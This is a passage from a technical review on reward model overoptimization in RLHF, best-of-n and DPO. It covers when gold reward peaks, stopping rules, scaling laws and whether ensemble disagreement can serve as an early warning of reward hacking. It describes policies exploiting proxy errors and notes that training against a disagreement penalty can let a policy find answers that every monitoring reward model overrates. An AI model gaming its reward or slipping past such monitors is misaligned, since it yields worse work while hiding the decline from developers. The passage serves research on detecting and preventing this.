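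The rules that used no such evaluation did badly. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed stage saved the most computation but ended 64.5% of healthy runs too soon.

A forecast can still save a developer the computation needed to confirm a decline. In the best-of-n example, with a standard error of 0.02 on each measurement, gold reward has to fall by almost 0.06 before the drop is twice its own standard error. That happens at about 27,000 draws per prompt, compared with 1,400 at the peak. A forecast helps less in reinforcement learning, because the developer can keep copies of the policy during training and go back to the best one.

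How much training a forecast saves depends on how often the developer measures the gold score. In one run reported in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with a written rubric reached its best gold score, 31.2%, at around step 240. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. A developer who checked the gold score only at the end would have wasted the last 360 steps. Regular checks would have avoided most of that waste without a forecast.

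A forecast made before training has another use, which is to help choose the training recipe. Gao and colleagues give an example based on collecting fresh human comparisons and training a new reward model at intervals. If a run of total distance d has k equal stages, and a and b are the same in each stage, their formula becomes

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. A developer could weigh that benefit against the cost of the extra labels before starting. But Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected the formula to fail if the stages were very short.

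### Choosing the amount of optimization in advance

For best-of-n, a developer can also measure gold reward once on a set of sample prompts and use the resulting n for all later prompts. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It converts each proxy score into a rank u between 0 and 1 and looks for the n at which the average of

gold reward × (1 + n·log u) × u^(n−1)

is zero. The middle factor is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. The sum therefore compares the answers that become more likely as n increases with those that become less likely, and at the peak the two balance. If the curve has several turning points, the equation has several solutions, and the algorithm may find the wrong one.

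HedgeTune needs gold scores for the highest-ranked answers, where the failure occurs, so it requires a large pool of answers. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total, which was possible because their gold standard was a reward model. The method gives advance warning for new prompts, but its calibration data extend past the peak.

Gui and colleagues use far less data, with 32 answers per prompt, each labeled correct or incorrect. They split each task's prompts in half and check on one half whether the four answers with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than all 32. If so, they find the n that gives the best results on that half and cap n at that value on the other half.

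The check flagged six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all involving code. On those six, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. The reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicted where a limit would help nearly as well as the check did, scoring 0.972 against 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who already knows the ranking accuracy may therefore learn little from the check about which reward models are at risk, though the check can also be used directly to set a limit.

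Gui and colleagues also tried predicting the failures without labels, from the spread of the highest proxy scores, and this did worse than chance, at 0.355. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a different warning based on proxy scores alone. It uses the upper ends of two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples. The method is designed for reward models whose scores separate the two groups. The paper says more work is needed for cases where incorrect answers score higher on average. A developer without labels can't tell whether theirs is such a case.

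Theory offers a way to set n without tracing the curve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a given better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + ε·√n

C is the coverage, which is larger when the initial policy rarely produces the better policy's answers. ε is the reward model's typical error on the initial policy's answers. As the number of draws n grows, the first term falls because a good answer is more likely to appear, and the second rises because more of the reward model's errors are exposed. Their sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the error raises the best n by 59%.

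A developer can learn from this how n should change as the reward model improves, but can't get a usable value of n from it. Estimating ε requires gold scores, C depends on a better policy that the developer doesn't have, and the bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues say that it may be impossible to know the n at which overoptimization begins, especially for a single prompt.

Aouad and colleagues instead base the limit on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. M comparisons contain at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, the data can help choose among at most about 2pM answers, however far the policy moves. Choosing the best of that many normally distributed rewards gains at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)), where σ is their standard deviation. They therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). Under best-of-n,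 a developer with twice as many comparisons can then use about twice as many draws.

The test used reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and about a million gold scores covering 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The height of the peak closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well. The test didn't check the location of the peak, which is what the recommended budget concerns. The value of p is also unknown for real datasets, and a tenfold error in it shifts the budget by 2.3 nats. The theory shows only that optimizing further brings no extra gain, so the gold score could level off or fall.

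*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule based on how far the proxy could differ from the true reward, expressed as an angle between them. In small simulated environments, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling. But it stopped training so early that it missed between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Selection rules that tolerate a large n

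Because the right n is hard to find, several researchers have changed the selection rule so that choosing too large an n does little harm. Huang and colleagues' rule accepts an answer with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a threshold. A setting β controls how cautious the rule is, and once β is fixed, the guaranteed performance does not get worse as n increases. With a weak reward model on school mathematics problems, best-of-n with 8,192 draws lowered one policy's accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model they tested, best-of-n did about as well as the cautious rule, or slightly better.

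*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a rule that aims to beat the initial policy's answers as often as possible. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model normally handles. With this penalty, accuracy on the same kind of school mathematics problems kept improving as n grew, while under ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell.

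With these rules, one chooses how cautious to be instead of choosing n, and that choice may also require gold data. The best β for Huang and colleagues' rule depends on the same unknown C and ε, and their comparison used the β with the best measured accuracy. Performance is less sensitive to n once β is set, so they recommend tuning β and making n as large as the computing budget allows.

The best amount of optimization may depend on the goal. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring candidate, the researchers picked one at random and varied how strongly the choice favoured high scores. This reduced reward hacking only modestly, and no setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety-constraint violations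 under every type of scoring error.

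## Whether a fitted curve carries over to other data, methods and models

A developer who can't measure gold reward during a large training run could measure it in a small one and reuse the fitted curve. This works only if both the formula and its coefficients, a and b, carry over. Gold reward rises and then falls under many training methods, and the same formulas often fit it. But the location of the peak depends on a and b, which change with most of the factors researchers have varied.

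### From one training method to another

A curve fitted to one training method can't simply be reused for another, because the same KL divergence can have different effects under each. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy that the previous step produced.

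Even the same algorithm can reach its limit at very different distances. OpenAI reported a typical limit of about 10 nats for tasks such as summarization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used PPO on a small policy with 410 million parameters, and the policy's gold score collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. A developer who applied the 10-nat figure to the second setup would have greatly underestimated its limit. The two setups differ in task, models and training settings, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

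How a method restrains the policy also matters. PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows the drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues noticed that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

The curves for the two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward, so proxy reward is a better common axis, but only while the reward model stays the same. Each reward model has its own scale, so a score of 2 on one may correspond to a score of 5 on another.

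### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy straight on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the policy that maximizes reward r minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. That policy gives each answer its initial probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives

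r = β·log(probability under the policy / probability under the initial policy) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. Developers can therefore train the policy as if it were a reward model, with this r as its implicit reward.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such policies overoptimize. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three loss functions. As the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward grows, the DPO loss keeps falling, the SLiC loss stops falling once the lead reaches one, and the IPO loss falls until the lead reaches one and then rises. The gold measure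 was a win rate, the share of 256 held-out prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Under loose KL constraints, most of the largest policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this. The formula from reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

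However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so these data don't show which formula is better. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could easily hide the difference. Either formula can describe a hump that has already been measured, but their forecasts can differ greatly. In the earlier example with measurements at d = 1 and d = 2, switching formulas moved the predicted peak from 20 nats to 5. Rafailov and colleagues fitted curves to their results but did not report forecasts from the early part of a run.

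These policies overoptimize even though their training never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the initial policy gives two answers equal probability, and annotators have compared them twice and disagreed. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A policy that gives each answer 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 0.5% and puts the other 99% on an answer that annotators never compared with any other.

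A weak penalty may do less harm when the policy trains on fresh comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies learned to write stories through online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new answers at each step and a judge model picks the better one. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, excluding the final measurement at step 260. The weakest penalty did best here, whereas policies trained with the same loss on a fixed dataset degraded early under a weak penalty. The rating might still have fallen in a longer run.

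### How far more comparisons extend the budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in a and b as they varied the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one for the height of the peak. Leaving out constants, the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The part about K is the ceiling of σ·√(2·KL) derived earlier. The part about M comes from a similar argument, which treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

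1. As before, M comparisons cover on average at most 2pM answers that are relevant to a given prompt, where p is the chance that an answer is relevant.
2. The data say nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward is μ, the same as the initial policy's average.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, which is the lead over μ of the best relevant answer in the data, or zero if there is no lead.
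4. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t·lead) over those relevant answers. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
5. Since t times the average of Z can't exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ), the gain is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + t·σ²/2.

Choosing the best t gives a limit of σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). This has the same form as the KL ceiling, and the lower of the two limits applies. Noisy labels don't affect the argument, because it depends only on which answers appear in the data.

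The researchers also show that a developer can get the full ranking of about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. For large M, this guarantees a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit. That corresponds to a factor of two in KL budget, so a considerable gap remains between the guarantee and the limit.

More data extends the KL budget very slowly. With p = 1, the budget is log M, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 12.6 nats for 300,000. Using 300 times as much data less than doubles the budget and raises the maximum gain by only 35%. The budget grows by 5.7 nats whatever p is, but the proportional increase is larger if few answers are relevant. With p = 0.1, the budget more than doubles, from 4.6 to 10.3 nats.

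Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 answers and paired them into 300 comparisons. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a line in √M explained only 80% and a line in M only 57%.

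The high percentages rule out fast growth with M but provide little evidence about the exact form. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M and log M differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when both are scaled to match at the two ends. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did.

The test also doesn't show that M begins to limit the gain where the theory predicts. The largest n was 8,192, or 8 nats. If p were 1, log M would pass 8 nats at about 3,000 comparisons, after which the KL limit should apply and more data shouldn't help. But the gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p was below about 0.01, or the extra data helped in a way that the ceiling doesn't describe, by making the reward model rank answers more accurately. The second explanation seems likelier to be at least part of the reason. The test prompts were all new, so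 the proxies had been trained on none of the answers they ranked, and the theory taken literally would predict no gain. The researchers treat p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt generalize to another.

M also grew only as prompts were added, starting from 600 comparisons on just two prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. Still, a smooth curve fits the results down to 600 comparisons, so this setup probably lacks the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons below which Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat guessing.

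The law did hold for a second way of optimizing, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that weights each answer by the exponential of its score. But this method only reweighted the same 8,192 answers, so it couldn't drift towards new kinds of answer as a trained policy can. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

### A plateau and a fall are different warnings

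Aouad and colleagues' ceiling rises with KL and then stays flat, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted a curve that eventually falls. A developer who optimizes too far ends up with a worse policy if gold reward falls, but only wastes computation if it levels off.

The ceiling doesn't show where gold reward will start to fall, because it limits what the best possible use of the data could achieve, and a real policy can start to decline well below it. The theory also leaves out extremal failures, the most likely cause of a serious fall. In the theory, unseen answers have the same expected reward as the initial policy's answers, so a policy that drifts towards them loses its gain but ends up no worse than it started. But in Gao and colleagues' formula, gold reward eventually drops below its starting value and keeps dropping.

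A log M budget is therefore best read as the point beyond which a developer has no reason to expect further gains from efficient selection, and it is a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, so even the pooled data would support only about 8 nats. Their policies were still improving at up to about 50 nats because PPO uses much more KL for the same gain.

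### Larger policies

Developers would most like to forecast a large policy's peak from a small one. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which supports such forecasts. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. They had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both policies. They saw similar results with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but they tested only two policy sizes and called for a more careful study.

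Later results are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with direct judges, which give only the verdict. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and the two smaller policies at around step 460, near the end of the recorded run. Under a direct judge of the same size, the largest policy peaked at step 450 and reached a higher rating than the smaller ones.

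This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because training steps don't measure KL and a larger policy may learn faster. But a developer who had watched the small policies under the reasoning judge would have expected at least 400 safe steps, whereas the larger policy lost quality from step 130. The results aren't averaged over several seeds, so some of the difference may be chance.

In direct alignment, size had the opposite effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimized almost immediately and moved much further from its starting point under the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was more robust, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so making the policy larger also improves the proxy. The result therefore fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies peak later,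 but it can't isolate the effect of policy size.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula for this repeated retraining, given earlier, follows from adding up k short runs, each covering a distance d/k and gaining (d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)). The benefit over one long run is b·d·log k, which comes entirely from b, so retraining doesn't reduce the steady loss to noise that they associate with a.

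The derivation assumes that a and b are the same in every stage and that distances add across stages. The second has some support, since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Neither assumption was tested across repeated stages.

Wolf and colleagues later ran four rounds of retraining, with 6,000 PPO steps per round, a gold model of 7 billion parameters and eight random seeds for most setups. The best approach pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, so the coefficients changed. Gold scores turned negative beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed positive in the last. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

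Pooling explains only part of the improvement. Reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round models, although not as well as those trained on the pooled data. Since they used the same amount of data as the first-round models, their improvement must have come from the new answers.

The formula describes a policy that starts each round where the last one ended. Trained this way, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers, which left later rounds with little to optimize. Starting each round from a blend of the previous starting point and the trained policy worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

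The formula's main prediction concerns stages short enough to end before the peak. Each of these rounds ran well past it, so the experiment was not a fair test of that prediction. The formula also implies that repeating a stage that loses gold reward multiplies the loss. The experiment does show that a curve fitted in one round forecasts the next poorly. It also suggests that later reward models may not undo the damage from missing a warning in an early round.

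### Whether accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts robustness

If curves don't carry over, a developer might still predict robustness from a test of the reward model that takes little compute. The obvious candidate is its loss on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this, but they related held-out loss to gold reward only at n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 5.9 nats, which doesn't show where each curve peaks. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the proxy with the highest held-out loss was among those that did not overoptimize under best-of-n.

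Later work mostly finds a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two, and policies optimized against reward models of similar accuracy could overoptimize quite differently. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate under DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relation under IPO, but it disappeared when they compared policies of the same size.

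How well a reward-model test predicts overoptimization depends heavily on which comparisons it includes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, where the gold measure can be whether the answer is correct. They fitted the best-of-n formula to the gold and proxy curves up to n = 1,024. They measured the degree of overoptimization as γ, the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve, and checked how well 16 test designs predicted it. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that each design explains, for two policies.

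| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², mathematics policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
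| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design fails partly because a reward model could pass by preferring short answers, since human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407. The designs with many varied wrong answers are closer to best-of-n, where a single wrong answer with a very high score is enough to make the selection wrong.

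Predicting γ with an r² of 0.94 doesn't give developers the predictor they need, because γ doesn't measure where gold reward peaks. Suppose the proxy curve is a straight line with slope 1. A gold curve that rises forever at half that slope has γ = 1. One that follows d(1 − 0.3·d), and so peaks at 2.8 nats and then falls, has γ = 0.95 over the range that Kim and colleagues used. γ therefore barely distinguishes a reward model that eventually makes the policy worse from one that never does. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating γ as a target, because the designs that predicted it best were not the best at predicting the results of PPO. The best r² is also probably somewhat inflated, because it was the highest of 16 designs tested on 14 reward models.

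A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges at every size, but policies trained by direct judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their peaks were 126 Elo points higher on average, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. For one reasoning judge, a saved version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

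Some of this reversal may come from the gold model, which was itself a direct judge from the same model family. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the story from the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too close to half to confirm or rule out this explanation.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for why a reward model's accuracy predicts so little. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Errors on very improbable answers, or on answers that score below average, therefore make little difference. Some errors help. For example, suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest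 are bad answers with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the mediocre answer's probability initially grows about nine times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer a low score prevents this.

One study compared the accuracy of 13 reward models with the gain in gold reward when four language models were trained against them. Ignoring errors that are harmless under the theory usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study measured the gain from training, not where gold reward peaks, which may be even harder to predict.

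This explanation also implies that a reward model's robustness depends on the policy, since the same error can be harmless for one policy and harmful for another. Results in *RewardBench 2* (2025) fit this. Eight strong reward models that shared their origins with the policy had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

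*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading, because benchmarks use ready-made answers, while in training the reward model scores only answers the current policy writes. A developer could measure accuracy on the policy's answers instead, but these change throughout training, and labelling them requires the gold measurements that the test was supposed to replace.

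## Disagreement among reward models as a warning sign

A developer can measure disagreement between reward models without the gold measurements needed to fit a curve, which must come from the run itself or from an earlier run that closely resembles it. The developer trains several reward models on the same kind of preferences, scores the policy's answers with each, and tracks how far apart the scores are.

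### Why reward models should disagree on unfamiliar answers

Preference data rarely determine a single reward model. Suppose the better answer in every training comparison is both longer and better sourced. One reward model may learn to reward length and another to reward sources. Both predict the annotators' choices perfectly and agree on any answer that resembles the training data. If a policy then starts writing long answers without sources, the length-based score rises and the source-based score falls. Rising disagreement might therefore mark the point where the data no longer determine which answers are better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes reward models like these as underspecified by the preference data.

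Disagreement between reward models can reveal only errors that differ between them. If both models had learned to reward length, both would score the long, unsourced answers highly, and disagreement would stay low.

Scores have no natural zero, so two models can also rank every answer identically and still give scores five points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two answers' scores in each comparison. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

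Developers can hold an additional reward model out of training and use it to check the policy, lower the reward for answers on which several models disagree, or raise an alarm when disagreement passes a threshold. Only the alarm is an early warning, but most of the evidence comes from the other two uses.

### A second reward model held out of training

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies with PPO against a reward model from one half and scored the policies' answers with reward models from the other. They subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out dataset so that all the scores had the same zero point.

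Scores from the reward model used for training and the held-out model closely matched for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the held-out model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against the smaller ones eventually scored poorly under a held-out model with 52 billion parameters.

The meaning of a gap between the two reward models' average scores depends on both models' errors. Let q be the true quality of an answer, q + e₁ its score from the model used for training, and q + e₂ its score from the held-out model. If e₂ averages zero over the policy's answers, the held-out model's average score equals the policy's average quality, and the gap equals the average of e₁, which is the reward the policy earns from the training reward model's errors.

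The gap can therefore widen even when quality isn't about to fall. In the earlier example of a proxy with independent normal noise, the gap keeps widening but true reward never falls, so an alarm based on the size of the gap would eventually give a false alarm.

A fall in the held-out score is a better signal. But if e₂ averages zero, that score starts to fall exactly when quality does, so it gives no early warning. The score would still let a developer find the peak in quality without gold measurements.

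In practice, e₂ is unlikely to average zero. Bai and colleagues caution that their experiments are not conclusive because both models may fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both models were built on language models with the same pretraining data, so the test may understate reward hacking. The test also limited answers to 32 tokens, so the policies could add little padding.

When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare successive versions of a policy, they found that the reward model's scores significantly overestimated the improvement. Much of the discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the held-out prompts used for scoring. A second reward model that scored answers to the same prompts would not have revealed this mismatch.

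### Whether disagreement tracks error on individual answers

Disagreement can stand in for gold measurements only if it is related to error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak relation. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Every member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

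With human labels, researchers can't easily tell whether a model is wrong or the annotators are divided. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a test using labels from another model, the oracle. Because they knew the oracle's exact probability for each choice, they could measure error as the KL divergence between the predicted and the oracle's probabilities. They measured disagreement as the variance of the ensemble members' predictions. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42.

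A rank correlation of 0.36 between error and disagreement is too weak for disagreement to identify most bad scores. If the two followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, flagging the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would catch about a quarter of the worst 10% of errors, compared with a tenth if comparisons were flagged at random. In a related experiment, Gleave and Irving found that choosing which comparisons to label by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and speculated that an ensemble of thousands might work.

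This is not decisive evidence against using disagreement as an alarm. An alarm can average disagreement over thousands of answers, so a signal that is unreliable for a single answer could still be reliable for a whole run. The experiment also used ready-made summaries, whereas the worst errors may appear only after a policy has been optimized against a reward model.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold reward. It was −0.05 on answers from the initial policy and −0.70 on answers from an adversarial policy, which was trained to find answers that one reward model scored highly and the other did not. They concluded that disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality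 only when it is high.

That pattern would suit an alarm, which needs to respond only to high disagreement. However, the strong correlation may be largely due to how the paper defines disagreement, as the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's. The first model's scores were similar for both sets of answers, so a high value may mostly mean that the second model gave a low score. The result would then show that bad answers can be identified from a held-out model's scores, not that they can be identified from the spread of scores.

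Ordinary training may also rarely produce such answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained another policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They looked for answers with above-average proxy scores but gold scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. This overoptimized policy produced them for only 1.3% of test prompts, compared with 100% for the adversarial policy. Ordinary overoptimization may therefore make many answers slightly worse, and disagreement is least informative on such answers.

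### Whether disagreement rises during training

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that disagreement among reward models grows as a policy optimizes. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to their source. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

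The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks.

The researchers also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning on the Reddit task. Every 2,000 steps, they drew five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. A sensitive signal may therefore require several separately pretrained models, which cost far more to train than several fine-tuned copies of one model.

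The rank correlation between reward models can fall even if their errors don't grow. Suppose each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error. The correlation between two models' scores is then the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.8. Training often makes a policy's answers more alike. If the variance of their quality drops to 0.25 while the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.5. A healthy run could therefore show the same decline, because answers of similar quality are harder to rank.

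In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems against three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They tracked disagreement between the reward models alongside the true reward, which was the share of correct answers. They repeated this from three starting policies, which differed in how strongly earlier DPO training had held them to their original behaviour. They report that disagreement correlated with the gap between proxy and true reward, most strongly for the most constrained starting policy.

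This is weak evidence. The paper's summary of the results describes the correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", and the onset of hacking only as latest, middle or earliest. The paper defines the gap as proxy reward minus true reward and reports that it was mostly negative, which means the proxy underestimated performance, but it concludes that the proxy overestimated it. One gap reached about minus three million, perhaps because the calculation divides by an initial reward that can be close to zero. The paper also reports a perfect ordering across the three conditions as significant at the 5% level, although three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

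### Penalizing disagreement

Most work on ensembles uses disagreement to prevent overoptimization instead of predicting it. In the experiments described earlier, Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Besides the plain average, they tried two more cautious rules. With k reward models, worst-case optimization uses the lowest score:

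R = min(R₁, …, R_k)

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average:

R = mean(R₁, …, R_k) − λ · (1/k) · Σ (R_i − mean)²

The table shows how all three rules score two invented answers. The average gives a higher score to the disputed answer, while both cautious rules give a higher score to the one the models agree on.

| Five scores | Average | Worst case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
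|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, −1.0 | 1.40 | −1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With 25% of the labels swapped, best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws led to overoptimization under the plain average but not under either cautious rule. All three rules reached a higher final gold reward than single reward models did on average, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.

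Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. To eliminate it, Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2.

These results support using disagreement to prevent overoptimization, but they don't show that it can forecast when quality will peak. A disagreement penalty helps if it lowers the rank of a few answers that one model badly overrates. It can help even if disagreement rises only after quality has started to fall, or rises just as much in healthy runs.

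Penalizing disagreement between reward models during training may make it less reliable as a warning sign. The policy learns to avoid answers on which the models disagree, and it can do so by finding answers that all of them overrate. Disagreement could then stay low while quality falls. A developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should keep at least some of the monitoring models out of the training reward.

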